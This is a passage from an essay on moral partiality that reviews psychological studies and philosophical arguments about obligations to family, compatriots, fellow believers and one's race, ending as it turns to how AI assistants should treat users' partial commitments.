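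The researchers therefore built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two tendencies separately. *Instrumental harm* is a willingness to harm innocent people for a greater good. *Impartial beneficence* is a tendency to endorse helping everyone equally, even at a cost to oneself or people one is close to. The researchers began with 94 statements, which they revised with the help of 11 philosophers, including Singer and Kagan. They asked 960 people to rate the remaining 77 and used the answers to choose the final nine, four about harm and five about beneficence. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One beneficence statement says that a person must sacrifice their own leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.

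Among ordinary people, scores for beneficence and harm were independent. Those who scored high on beneficence tended to be more empathetic and more religious, while those who scored high on harm tended to be less empathetic and to have more psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely associated. Philosophers may have worked out through reflection that both attitudes follow from one principle. But they may also have adopted a theory first and then answered to fit it.

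The beneficence score is a rough measure of impartiality. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* classifies three of the score's five statements as about duties to help and one as about whether failing to act is as bad as acting wrongly. Only the remaining statement is about treating close and distant people alike. A mother could agree that she should give up a leg for a stranger and still believe that she should save her son first.

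### Prompting people to use intuition or reason

If partiality is a gut reaction that reasoning corrects, people should become more impartial when they reason. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, tested this in three experiments with 970 people. Before completing the scale, a random half of the participants read a short passage that praised emotion or intuition as a way of making decisions and told them to rely on it. The others read a passage that praised reason. The table gives the average scores.

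| Experiment | Participants | Harm, intuition | Harm, reason | Beneficence, intuition | Beneficence, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 246 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 461 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

In every experiment, people who relied on intuition were less willing to accept harm than those who relied on reason, by about half a point on average. Their support for impartial beneficence hardly differed, at 4.22 with intuition and 4.23 with reason across the three experiments. With this many participants, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction is unlikely. The contrast between the two halves of the scale was clear in the first and third experiments but fell just short of significance in the second.

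These results count against the idea that people are partial only until they stop to think, but they are much weaker evidence that partial convictions survive reflection. People can read a few sentences in praise of reason without examining a conviction, and participants could guess what the researchers thought a reasonable person would answer. Only one of the five statements is about favouring those close by, so a real change of mind about family could have had little effect on the score.

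Time limits and memory tasks have their own problems. In *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of this research, Capraro (2019) points out that people who have to answer within ten seconds may already have done their thinking while reading the instructions. Researchers can also give people digits to memorise while they decide, but this can only hinder deliberation, not encourage it. None of these techniques can show what a parent would believe after long reflection, such as a month spent reading Sidgwick.

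Capraro and colleagues suggest that the tendency to favour friends and family may withstand deliberation because it would have been so useful to our ancestors. This explanation would suit a debunker. If it is right, a stubborn bias would produce the same scores as a well-founded conviction.

### Choosing a stranger over a cousin

Singer's own life illustrates the difficulty. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, recount that Singer gives 40% of his income to effective charities, but that when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his arguments allowed. He said that perhaps it was harder than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother". He may have meant that his principle is hard to live by, which he could say without doubting the principle, or that his mother had a claim on him that it leaves out.

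The researchers also studied how people judge someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative. In one of their stories, John helps a new neighbour move in furniture. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. When only one person was moving in, participants in the first study rated John's goodness slightly higher for helping a stranger (6.27 out of 7) than for helping his cousin (6.07). When both were moving in and he helped only one, they rated him lower for choosing the stranger (4.91) than for choosing his cousin (5.35).

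The preference for someone who chose the relative appeared in all five studies. The extra credit for helping a lone stranger was less reliable, and in the last three studies it appeared only when the researchers pooled the results. Participants also thought it worse to ignore a cousin than to ignore a stranger. When the researchers asked directly about how well each choice fulfilled the person's obligations, participants rated choosing the relative at 6.27 on a nine-point scale and choosing the stranger at 5.20.

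People therefore seem to believe in special obligations to relatives, not just to feel more affection for them. The belief looks fairly mild, though. A score of 4.91 is on the good side of the scale, so participants thought less of John for choosing the stranger but didn't think he was a bad person. The two neighbours also needed the same help, whereas in the treatment case the stranger needs it more.

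The last study tested roles that require impartiality. Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students who want to meet her on their day off, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. Participants thought better of her for meeting the student she didn't know. If people simply approved of whatever helped a relative, the change of role should have made no difference. Their judgments were sensitive to the fact that some roles require impartiality, which defenders of partiality also accept, as one would expect of a conviction that people can reason about.

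A debunker might reply that people approve of whatever arrangement suits them. Most people would like their relatives to be loyal, but would lose out if professors favoured their own families. In four studies with 2,086 participants, reported in *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) found a pattern that fits this reply. As Capraro and colleagues summarise it, people tended to prefer a friend or spouse who was not an impartial utilitarian, but did not have this preference for political leaders. A friend who might give my share to a needier stranger is worse for me, so I would have reason to avoid such a friend whether or not friends owe each other anything special.

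### Relatives who are strangers, and friends who are relatives

Kin and close companions are usually the same people, so it is hard to tell whether people care about genetic relatedness or the relationship itself. Only one of these ties is present when a family adopts a child, or when someone learns from a DNA test that they have a sister. If judgments of obligation followed genetic relatedness, people would think they owe little to an adopted brother and a lot to a sister they had never met. If judgments followed the relationship, people would think they owe an adopted brother as much as any other brother, and owe the sister little until the two got to know each other.

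These cases are less decisive than they look. The evolved cues to kinship, such as growing up together, are present with an adopted brother and absent with an unknown sister, so an evolved kin psychology would produce roughly the same judgements that the relationships view predicts.

| Case | Judgments follow genes | Judgments follow evolved cues to kinship | Judgments follow the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
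| Adopted brother, raised together from infancy | Weak obligation | Strong | Strong |
| Full sister, first met at forty | Strong | Weak | Weak, then growing with contact |
| Unrelated friend, first met at forty | None | Weak | Growing with contact |

Strong obligations to adopted children would refute a crude theory that ties partiality to shared genes, but they would not undermine the debunker's argument. Friendships between people who meet as adults are a better test of whether kin psychology explains partiality, although a debunker can explain friendship by the advantages of returning favours.

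McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, came close to separating the two ties. They asked 1,310 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how obligated a person was to help someone with an everyday problem, such as finding a seat on a crowded train while on crutches. In the first experiment, the relatives were estranged. The second compared estranged relatives with relatives who had grown up in the same household, still talked every few days and were "like best friends". The table shows the ratings when only one person needed help.

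| Comparison | More distant person | Closer relative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger and estranged sibling | 28.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 |
| Stranger and estranged cousin | 22.6 | 40.9 | 18.3 |
| Estranged cousin and estranged sibling | 43.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, second experiment | 44.1 | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Close cousin and close sibling | 70.5 | 75.2 | 4.7 |

These ratings don't follow genetic relatedness. Relatedness is 0 for a stranger, 1/8 for a cousin and 1/2 for a sibling, so the step from cousin to sibling is three times as large as the step from stranger to cousin. In the ratings, the step from stranger to cousin is more than twice as large as the step from cousin to sibling. Friendship also mattered more than the degree of kinship, and a close cousin scored about 18 points higher than an estranged sibling.

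McManus and colleagues also asked how close the people in the stories were and how often they had helped each other. Participants who thought the sibling was much closer than the cousin, or had helped much more, tended to see a larger difference in obligation (correlations from 0.21 to 0.60). The correlations for relatedness were only 0.02 to 0.13. People may be using "sister" as a clue to how two people have treated each other. But participants answered all these questions together, so some may have decided who owed more and then adjusted their guesses about the past.

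Even so, estranged relatives scored well above strangers. The relationships view can explain this only if an old relationship still counts, and participants could reasonably assume that estranged sisters had once shared a home. A case involving a sister nobody knew about would be a cleaner test, because participants could not assume a shared past.

Other evidence suggests that kinship increases partiality beyond the effect of closeness. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* describes studies in which people favoured relatives over friends to whom they felt equally close, an effect that researchers call the "kinship premium". In an experiment that McManus and colleagues describe, people held a painful squat against a wall to earn money for a relative, and held it longer for a parent or sibling than for a grandparent or cousin. McManus and colleagues also cite research in which adolescents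 and young adults thought it more wrong not to help genetic relatives than non-genetic ones.

Lieberman and colleagues found that years spent together mattered even between adopted siblings and step-siblings. People seem to care about both shared history and kinship. The belief that one owes more to a long-standing companion than to an estranged sibling is harder to explain by kin selection than the belief that one owes more to relatives than to strangers.

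### What impartial people think about their families

McManus and colleagues found that people who score high on impartial beneficence rated obligations to strangers higher than other people did, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.42. But they often rated obligations to relatives higher too, and the gap between the two was not consistently smaller, even though impartiality might be expected to narrow it. They seem to think that everyone is owed more, without thinking that everyone is owed the same.

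The researchers suggest that how widely people extend their concern may have little effect on family obligations. They add that a resource that could be split equally, such as money, might have brought out more impartiality. A measure of identification with humanity has given a different result. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* reports this result using a Chinese version of the scale. Identifying with humanity may be closer to impartiality than a willingness to give up a leg.

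What people endorse can also differ from what they do. Kahane and colleagues note that the median British donor gave £168 a year to charity, roughly 0.6% of the median salary of about £27,000 at the time. The same is true within families. *Neural representations of the value of helping the family during adolescence* reports that adolescents gave up more for their families than for friends or strangers, but that their stated sense of family obligation didn't predict how much they gave. This is awkward for a debunker who follows Hume in thinking that the sense of duty follows the passions. If generosity to family and belief in a duty to family vary independently, an evolutionary explanation of the generosity may not explain the belief, though one null result among adolescents is not enough to show that the two vary independently.

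### Young children's obligations to strangers

Several studies have found that young children are less partial than older children and adults. This is unexpected if partial beliefs are an evolved starting point that reason gradually corrects. Marshall, Wynn and Bloom (2020), in *Do Children and Adults Take Social Relationship Into Account*, told 214 children and 72 adults about people who did or didn't help a friend or a stranger. Adults think that someone who ignores a friend is meaner than someone who ignores a stranger, and that someone who helps a stranger is nicer than someone who helps a friend. Children of eight or nine increasingly share these views, while five- and six-year-olds pay much less attention to the relationship.

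Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022), in *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, extended the research to five societies, with 1,140 participants. Children heard about a child who had fallen over or was hungry, and said whether a parent, friend or stranger who was present had to help. The youngest generally thought all of them did. In the United States and Germany, older children came to think only parents were obliged to help. Older children in India and Japan generally still included friends and strangers, and those in Uganda were more likely to include them than younger children were.

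*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) concludes that growing up can narrow people's concern for others as well as widen it. This challenges the view that people start out caring only about those close to them and come to care about others through reasoning. Singer's "escalator of reason" was mainly a theory about history, so it could still be true, but these findings about children don't support it.

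The findings don't show that young children are impartial in Sidgwick's sense. The questions about parents, friends and strangers involved no conflict, and a child can think that a stranger must help and also that a parent must help more. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello found some sign of this in *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents* (2021). Their six-year-olds expected a parent, more than another child, to give up water for a thirsty child, and more often gave reasons such as "She has to help".

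It is also unclear whether the older children have learned something or lost something. Marshall and colleagues suggest that they may absorb their society's values, but also that they may come to understand that help is costly and that helping one person can mean neglecting another. The second change would improve their understanding. Younger children's wider concern also leads to judgments that few utilitarians would accept. When the researchers made American children choose between lives, the children tended to save two dogs rather than one person.

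The late development of partial beliefs is a problem for the debunker, but it does not refute the debunking argument, since evolved traits can develop late, as beards do. However, the differences between Uganda and the United States suggest that culture strongly influences how far people think obligations extend. A debunker who relies on kin selection alone would not have predicted those differences.

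### Concern beyond the group

History offers evidence about reflection over a longer period than any experiment. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that standard evolutionary accounts don't explain how far moral concern has spread. Those accounts predict concern for relatives and allies, but many people now believe in human rights for foreigners who can do nothing for them, and in protecting animals, which can neither cooperate nor retaliate.

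Buchanan and Powell think evolution is still relevant, because people evolved a flexible moral capacity that responds to conditions. They think people tend to develop exclusive moralities where disease, scarcity or hostile neighbours are a serious threat, and can develop more inclusive ones where life is safer. Reasoning can then help to extend concern, but it depends on institutions that keep people safe. Cofnas explains universal benevolence in a similar way, but uses the influence of safety to debunk the principle, while Buchanan and Powell use it to explain how moral progress is possible.

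Buchanan and Powell's argument is good evidence that evolved group loyalties don't determine what people believe after generations of argument. It is less relevant to the payer's child. Someone can campaign to abolish slavery because they think nobody may own another person, and still put their own children first. Most of the changes they describe gave outsiders basic protections, not an equal claim on everybody's time and money. The history therefore resembles the pattern among people who score high on impartial beneficence, in that obligations to strangers grow while obligations to family remain.

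### What agreement after reflection can establish

Suppose most people still believed, after long and careful thought, that parents owe more to their own children. How strongly this supported the belief would depend on how often reflection removes such beliefs when they are false. Take someone who starts with a confidence of 0.5 and thinks the belief would survive reflection with probability 0.9 if it were true. If it would survive with probability 0.8 even if it were false, its survival raises their confidence only to about 0.53. If the probability of a false belief surviving were 0.45 instead, their confidence would rise to about 0.67. These figures are invented, and no experiment has measured the real ones.

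The history of racial favouritism suggests that reflection can remove a belief that once seemed natural to many people. Belief in special duties to one's children has been criticised since Plato, who proposed that the rulers of his ideal city should raise their children in common, and it remains very widespread, which counts in its favour. But racial favouritism had victims who organised against it, whereas nearly everyone who reflects on parental duties is somebody's child and many are parents. A debunker would also expect attachments to one's children to be harder to dislodge than attachments to a race, whether or not any duties underlie them.

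The importance of agreement also depends on what morality is. If moral truths are independent of people's attitudes, as Singer and de Lazari-Radek believe, even unanimous agreement is only evidence, and a shared bias could explain it. If values come from attitudes, as Street thinks, the attitudes people would keep after full reflection help determine what they have reason to do, so surviving reflection would be part of what makes a conviction correct. A rule consequentialist like Hooker can treat popular opinion as evidence of how well a rule would work. Rules do good only if people can learn and accept them, so if people condemn those who neglect their families, that is a reason to expect a strictly impartial rule to work badly.

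The payer still can't settle the matter by taking a poll. If the payer thinks about the two patients for a week and still believes the child should come first, it is useful to examine what happened during that week. The payer may have found a reason that would also convince someone with no children, or may only have noticed repeatedly how strong the feeling is.

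## Which ties justify favouritism: family, country, religion and race

A justification for favouring one's child is of little use if it equally justifies favouring one's race. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan places the common ties on a spectrum. Nearly everyone accepts favouring one's family, many are ambivalent about favouring one's nation, and most condemn favouring one's race. Defenders of nationalism often compare nations to families, while opponents compare them to races. McMahan thinks that neither comparison is close and that each tie needs separate examination.

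### Gomberg's comparison with racism

Gomberg (1990), in *Patriotism is like racism*, made the comparison with race in his title. His thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is that partiality to compatriots is no more justified than racism. A simple argument for that thesis runs:

1. Favouring people because of their race is unjustified, because race has no bearing on what people owe one another.
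2. Nationality has no more bearing on this than race does.
3. So favouring people because of their nationality is unjustified too.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum supports the claim about nationality. According to Boston Review's *Duties of Descent*, she objects that patriots define themselves by "a morally irrelevant characteristic", but she does not object to a patriotism that always gives way to loyalty to humanity.

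Patriots sometimes reply that racism is wrong because racists despise other races, whereas a patriot can wish foreigners well. Contempt does make racism worse, but racial favouritism isn't acceptable just because it involves no contempt. Most people would think it wrong for the payer in the treatment case to choose the patient of their own race, even if the payer despised nobody.

It is more promising to deny that nationality resembles race. The common objection that nationality can't matter because nobody chooses where to be born would also rule out special duties between parents and grown children, since nobody chooses their parents either. Compatriots usually live under the same laws, pay into the same public services and use the same schools, whereas people of the same race needn't have done anything together. They may share only a characteristic, as two strangers with the same blood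 type do, and lack a relationship like that of two sisters who grew up together. If relationships, not shared characteristics, justify partiality, a defender can accept Gomberg's view of race and reject his view of nationality, as long as compatriots have a relationship of the right kind.

### Kolodny's resonance test

In *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, Brewer-Davis sets out Niko Kolodny's attempt to say which relationships justify favouritism. Kolodny begins with two travellers who receive exactly the same help. One gets it from different people at each stage of the journey, and owes each helper thanks but no lasting loyalty. The other gets it all from one companion. Kolodny thinks this traveller has an open-ended reason to care about the companion, which would remain even after the traveller had repaid each favour.

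In Kolodny's terms, the reason to care about the companion *resonates* with the reasons to be grateful for each piece of help. It is a similar response, but it also reflects the importance of having shared the whole journey with one person. He proposes two principles of this kind:

- *Histories of encounter.* People have reason to respond to a long history with someone in a way that resembles the proper response to each encounter in it.
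- *Common histories and situations.* When two people have a similar personal history or situation, such as attending the same school or searching for a cancer cure, they have reason to respond to having it in common in a way that resembles the proper response to the history or situation itself.

The proposal explains why some ties don't justify favouritism. Passing someone in the doorway of a train calls for little response, so passing the same person every morning doesn't create much of a bond. A victim has reason to resent each act of abuse, so a long history of abuse gives no reason for loyalty to the abuser. Kolodny also excludes the ties between pirates and between members of prison gangs, because their joint activities call for guilt and reparation.

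Being of the same race isn't a history of encounters. Under the principle about common situations, it would justify favouritism only if being of a particular race were itself a situation that called for something like loyalty, and a racist would have to show that it is such a situation.

Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny's principles don't by themselves pick out which relationships justify partiality. As he states them, they cover guilt and resentment as well as gratitude, so he has to add that only relationships built on positive encounters justify it. But many relationships include both good and bad encounters. If one pirate has nursed another through scurvy and the other has whittled him a peg-leg in return, they seem to owe each other something despite the plundering. She also asks why single encounters matter so much, since a friendship can grow out of weekly cups of coffee, none of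 which calls for any special response. Her own answer is that people who spend time together gradually shape each other's minds.

This amendment wouldn't justify racial favouritism. Two white separatists who have influenced each other for years might have a reason to care about each other, but neither would have a reason to care about millions of white people they have never met.

Kolodny's test starts from the claim, which most impartial thinkers accept, that people should be grateful to those who help them. But a debunker can explain gratitude too, as Singer does when he traces friendship to the advantages of returning favours. Someone who accepts gratitude can also deny that the second traveller owes more than the first owes to all the helpers together. Kolodny relies on an intuition there, though one about shared history rather than relatives.

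### Parents, including merely genetic ones

Resonance fits the case of a parent who has raised a child for ten years. The parent has comforted the child hundreds of times, and each time had reason to see that the child was safe before turning to anything else. A continuing commitment to the child resembles those responses on a larger scale. The test fits less well on the day of the birth, when a father may not yet have met the baby but most people think he already has duties to it.

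McMahan suggests that parental duties have several sources, including the genetic connection, the decision to take responsibility for a child, and having caused a child to exist who needs care. The philosopher David Archard defends the last of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people who cause a child to exist must make sure that somebody raises it well, but need not raise it themselves. This would explain why a new father has a duty to a child with whom he shares no history. The causal account needs a limit, though, because a landlord who rents a couple the flat where they conceive a child has helped to cause its existence but plainly isn't its parent.

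Kolodny's first principle gives a sperm donor no reason for partiality towards a genetic child he has never met, because the two have no history of encounters. On Archard's view, he may have met his obligation if a willing couple are raising the child well. Whether the shared genes add anything is a separate question. In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, Rulli assumes for the sake of argument that people who want children have some duty to adopt, and examines eight possible reasons for wanting a genetic child instead, including family resemblance, psychological similarity, a kind of immortality and the genetic connection itself.

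Suppose a hospital sent two newborn girls home with the wrong parents. Ten years later both girls are ill, and a mother who has just learned of the mistake can pay to treat either the girl she has raised or the girl who carries her genes, but not both. Kolodny's test favours the girl she has raised, and I expect most parents would agree.

Defenders of partiality have good reason not to base their case on genetic ties. Hamilton's rule explains very well why people might care about these ties, so any belief that they matter morally is an easy target for debunking arguments. A defender who says that common descent by itself creates duties will also find it harder to exclude race, since racists commonly describe their race as an extended family.

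### What compatriots share

Ronald Dworkin argued that citizens can have associative duties to one another without having agreed to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such duties arise only in a "true community", whose members regard their responsibilities as special to the group, owed directly to each other, based on a general concern for each other's well-being, and showing equal concern for all members. A white supremacist organisation could meet all four, so the conditions don't distinguish patriotism from racism.

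David Miller's conditions for special duties exclude that organisation. He holds that such duties arise only from relationships that are intrinsically valuable and do not inherently involve injustice. The duties must also be integral to the relationship, so that people who ignored them would no longer have a relationship of that kind. Miller argues that nations can meet these conditions because their members identify with one another and see mutual obligation as part of belonging. He adds that people must balance their duties to compatriots against duties of global justice, such as respecting foreigners' human rights.

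But a group can be valuable and just without binding everyone it counts as a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neighbours who found a West Side Reading Group, declare everybody in the area a member, and require members to attend some of its meetings. The group does some good and wrongs nobody, but a resident who never joined hardly has a duty to attend. Miller could answer that a nation shapes its members' lives and a reading group doesn't. That is true, but other people shape our lives for worse as well as for better, and it isn't obvious why being shaped by a group should create a duty to it.

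Jeske (2025), in *Associative Obligations and Political Obligations*, finds a more general weakness in Dworkin's approach. Philosophers who compare citizens to relatives and friends switch between the words "relationship", "role" and "membership" without explaining the differences. They also assume that people acquire duties to family and friends without any voluntary act, which Jeske thinks is less plausible when examined closely. The differences between the terms matter in the payer's case because friends have a relationship, while the payer and a compatriot they have never met share only a membership. An argument about what people owe those whose relationship they value therefore doesn't automatically apply to what the payer owes the compatriot.

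In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race. He argues that partiality is appropriate between people with a shared history of doing good. Family members have such a history because they have looked after one another directly. Citizens have one on a much larger scale if, for example, they have together created a health service that treats everybody. A race hasn't done anything as a race, so racial favouritism has no comparable basis.

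Hurka's proposal is attractive because it doesn't depend on how warmly people feel about their country. But much of any nation's history consists of harm, and many citizens had no part in its achievements. People also do good together across borders. Doctors and health workers from many countries eradicated smallpox, and a vaccinator might have more of a history of doing good with a foreign colleague than with most compatriots.

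McMahan thinks shared values might justify a little favouritism towards compatriots if the values are worthy and important to people's lives, but could never create a duty to favour them. Two philosophers who love rational argument might perhaps be justified in favouring each other, but if this were a duty, either could escape it by converting to mysticism. Values also aren't divided along national borders, and people usually admire their national character because their national culture taught them to.

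McMahan thinks compatriots have duties to each other that come from fair play and gratitude. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share to support the others in it. They have also inherited a language, institutions and an artistic tradition from their nation, and should help to preserve these for later generations. He says these aren't really associative duties, because they arise from benefits people have received and not from a shared identity.

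These arguments are harder to debunk than an appeal to national feeling, but they don't quite support favouring *compatriots*. A foreign nurse may have worked and paid taxes in a country for twenty years, while a citizen born abroad has never visited it. Under the principle of fair play, other taxpayers there have more reason to favour the nurse. Some cosmopolitans go further and argue that the global economy is a cooperative scheme, so fair play also creates duties to the workers abroad who make people's clothes and phones.

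Goodin thinks that special duties are a way of dividing up general ones, and that citizenship is a convenient way to assign people to states. He points out that states may also do things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners, such as tax and conscript them, so being a compatriot can't simply mean getting better treatment. McMahan objects that people in rich countries are often better placed to help poor foreigners than those foreigners' own compatriots are, because organisations such as Oxfam can deliver food and medicine. Goodin largely accepts this, since he thinks that people whose own states can't protect them are everyone's responsibility. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre defends the concern people feel for identifiable fellow citizens, such as trapped miners. It suggests extending that concern to foreigners, because trying to be completely impartial would probably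 be self-defeating.

Even if nations benefit their members, that wouldn't settle whether favouring compatriots is justified. Swift (2011) points out in *Legitimate Partiality, Parents and Patriots* that national relationships could make distinctive goods possible without being good overall. McMahan suspects that several overlapping groups could give people the same sense of belonging with less hostility to outsiders than nationalism tends to produce. Richard Arneson reviews recent arguments for a duty of patriotism in *Is Patriotism Immoral?* and finds them all inadequate. Philosophers can reject patriotism and still defend partiality in private life. Keller, for example, thinks people have special reasons to help their friends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who argue against patriotism of any sort.

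### Fellow believers

Defenders who allow people to favour compatriots will find it hard to rule out favouring other groups. Crooked Timber's *Patriotism and the Mearsheimer/Walt affair* (2006) argues that whatever permits people to promote their own nation's interests, within the bounds of justice, also permits them to promote the interests of other communities they identify with. Its examples are Jewish, Irish and Arab Americans. The same reasoning seems to extend to religious communities.

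Members of a congregation who have met every week for years have the kind of history that Kolodny describes. They have sung together, visited each other in hospital and buried each other's parents. The believer in the treatment case may live on another continent, so the payer can appeal only to the fact that they both have a history with the same religion. By Kolodny's second principle, this gives the payer a reason for solidarity if a personal history with the religion itself calls for something like loyalty. Believers think it does, but people outside the religion will often disagree, and the principle doesn't settle which of them is right.

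McMahan's remarks about shared values apply more strongly to religions than to nations. He thinks such values matter more when they have a large place in people's lives, and contrasts *Star Trek* fans, whose taste may reflect much of their outlook, with basketball fans who would switch teams if they moved to another city. Religious values often affect how people marry, eat, spend money and face death. But sharing them still seems only to permit favouring fellow believers, not to require it. If belief alone created a duty to fellow believers, a payer who lost their faith on the way to the hospital would also lose the duty.

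Mutual aid can create a duty. Someone who accepted meals and money from the congregation during a long illness should help when another member falls ill. The duty is one of fair play, so it covers whoever takes part in the arrangement. That includes an atheist neighbour who has been cooking for the congregation's sick for years, but a distant believer who doesn't take part gets no priority.

Religious teaching gives believers a more direct argument for favouring one another. In the letter to the Galatians, Paul tells Christians to do good to everyone, and especially to fellow believers. A Christian who accepts his authority has a reason to favour them that doesn't depend on feeling close to them. Critics of this favouritism can cite the same scriptures. When a lawyer asks Jesus who counts as a neighbour, Jesus tells the story of a Samaritan who rescues an injured traveller after a priest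 and a Levite have walked past. Samaritans and Jews were rival religious communities, so Jesus was praising a man who ignored that division.

The argument from religious teaching is only as strong as the case for the religion. Debunkers suggest that religions teach loyalty because loyal congregations last longer. This explanation would cast doubt on the teaching if a believer's only evidence for it were how natural it seems, but it wouldn't refute a believer who had independent reasons to trust the scripture. It also wouldn't affect the fair-play argument.

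### Race and common oppression

McMahan argues that neither physical traits nor supposed virtues can justify racial favouritism. The members of a race may share a skin colour or type of hair, but these traits obviously don't matter. The virtues that skin colour supposedly indicates might matter, but not all members of the race have them, and plenty of people of other races do. He thinks racists half know this and deceive themselves because they enjoy feeling superior.

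People who condemn white solidarity often approve of solidarity among black Americans, which looks inconsistent if race is irrelevant. The law professor Randall Kennedy thinks it is inconsistent. In his essay *My Race Problem and Ours*, he asks what part race should play in how a black American feels towards others. Howze, who defends feelings of racial kinship in *On Racial Kinship*, summarises Kennedy as arguing that they are mostly irrational and inappropriate, and sometimes immoral.

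In *Foundations of Black Solidarity*, Shelby bases this solidarity on common oppression, which he distinguishes from the black nationalist goal of collective self-realisation. This offers a way to approve of it without treating race as important in itself. McMahan makes a similar suggestion and draws a comparison with the deaf community in the United States, many of whose members feel strong solidarity. He says that deafness is no more morally significant than left-handedness, but that exclusion from much of American life gives deaf people a reason to support each other. In *Three Kinds of Race-Related Solidarity*, Lawrence Blum adds that mutual support and a sense of belonging are human goods, although people can put them to bad uses.

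This defence has the right limits. It doesn't justify favouritism within the dominant group, since white people in a society that favours them have no common oppression to resist. It also extends to people of any race who face the same oppression. A payer who belongs to a minority that hospitals often turn away might reasonably choose a patient from that minority, because other donors are likely to pass the patient over. But in the treatment case, neither patient can find the money elsewhere and the stranger needs it more, so a history of discrimination doesn't automatically settle who should get it.

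### Where debunking works best

The debunker's causal premise has the best support for children, because kin selection is the best established of the evolutionary explanations. It doesn't follow that the conviction about children is the weakest of the four, because strong evidence about what caused a conviction doesn't show how misleading that cause is.

People will favour their own group on almost any basis. McMahan cites experiments like Tajfel's, in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots on a screen. This alone led them to favour other overestimators, and McMahan infers that warm feelings towards a group needn't be evidence that membership matters. A debunker can use this result without begging the question. Cosker-Rowland requires an independent reason to call a process off-track, and everyone has one here, because no defender of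 partiality thinks that overestimating dots creates duties.

Feeling a tie is weaker evidence of a real claim the more often people feel one when no claim exists. As an invented example, suppose people feel a tie with probability 0.9 when a claim exists, and someone starts with confidence 0.5 that it does. If arbitrary labels create the feeling so easily that its probability is 0.75 even without a claim, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the feeling raises that person's confidence only to about 0.55. If its probability without a claim is 0.3, the ratio is 3 and confidence rises to 0.75.

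A defender would like to use the better figures for family feeling, since it responds to years of living together and not merely to labels a researcher hands out. But those figures depend on the assumption that living together creates moral claims. A debunker will answer that evolution made people sensitive to shared history because it used to indicate shared genes. Family feeling also doesn't follow shared history alone, since in the sibling studies, years together mattered little to people who had seen their mother with the newborn.

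The debunker has a strong case against national and racial *feeling*, and a weaker one against the feeling for a child one has raised. Both sides can agree that favouritism triggered by labels such as nationality or race is unreliable, but they dispute whether shared history matters, and so whether favouritism based on it is reliable.

Debunking a feeling doesn't undermine reasons that don't depend on it. Even if national pride and parental love are worthless as evidence, a citizen may have duties of fair play, and a parent who has caused a child's need may have a duty to the child. But fair play and gratitude support something narrower than patriotism, while the usual arguments about parents, such as their having caused the child's need and the benefits of reliable care, support much of what parents already believe.

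### Four verdicts on the treatment case

The table gives the verdict that each of three positions most likely implies as the tie to the first patient varies. In every case, the stranger would still benefit somewhat more. The debunker is someone like Singer, who gives no weight to the conviction itself. The defender of relationships accepts something like Kolodny's test, and the rule consequentialist follows Hooker.

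| First patient | Debunker | Defender of relationships | Rule consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payer's child | The stranger, unless an independent argument supports parental duties | The child, as a duty | The child, as a duty, because children need parents they can rely on |
| A compatriot the payer has never met | The stranger | Probably the stranger; at most a permission to choose the compatriot | The stranger, unless a public rule assigns this kind of help to citizens |
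| A fellow believer | The stranger | A permission, if a history with the religion calls for loyalty | The stranger, unless both belong to a useful mutual-aid scheme |
| Someone of the same race | The stranger | The stranger, with a possible exception for common oppression | The stranger, with a possible exception where discrimination blocks other help |

The verdict on the compatriot follows from the better arguments for patriotism. Gratitude to a nation gives people reason to maintain its institutions, but paying one patient's bill does little to maintain them. Fair play gives the compatriot a claim on the health system that citizens fund together, not on the payer's savings. Jeremy Davis argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021) that partiality to compatriots applies only within a limited scope. If he is right, voters could reasonably put citizens first when they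 set up a pension scheme, but a private donor choosing between two sick people would have no such reason to favour the compatriot.

Miller might reply that national community gives the compatriot some priority even here. He would still have to weigh that priority against the stranger's greater need, and a tie shared with tens of millions of people can't add much weight to each person's claim.

Defenders accept that even the child's priority has limits. McMahan thinks a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers, but may not kill an innocent child to obtain organs for two of their own. He expects the limits to be tighter for compatriots, because the tie is weaker. The payer is deciding whom to help and harms nobody by paying for the child, so this is the kind of choice in which a parental tie can matter most.

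## Whether AI systems should discount or honour partial commitments

The payer might ask an AI assistant which patient to help, or might already have decided and tell it to send the money to the child's hospital. The assistant needs some view of what parents owe their children to answer the question, but it may be able to send the money without one. In both cases, developers have already trained the assistant partly on human judgments, many of which are partial.

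Three questions can have different answers: what an AI system should learn from people's partial judgments, what it should advise, and whom it should favour when it acts for a user. For example, a developer could train a model to give every child's interests equal weight and still want it to follow the payer's instruction.

### How impartial language models are

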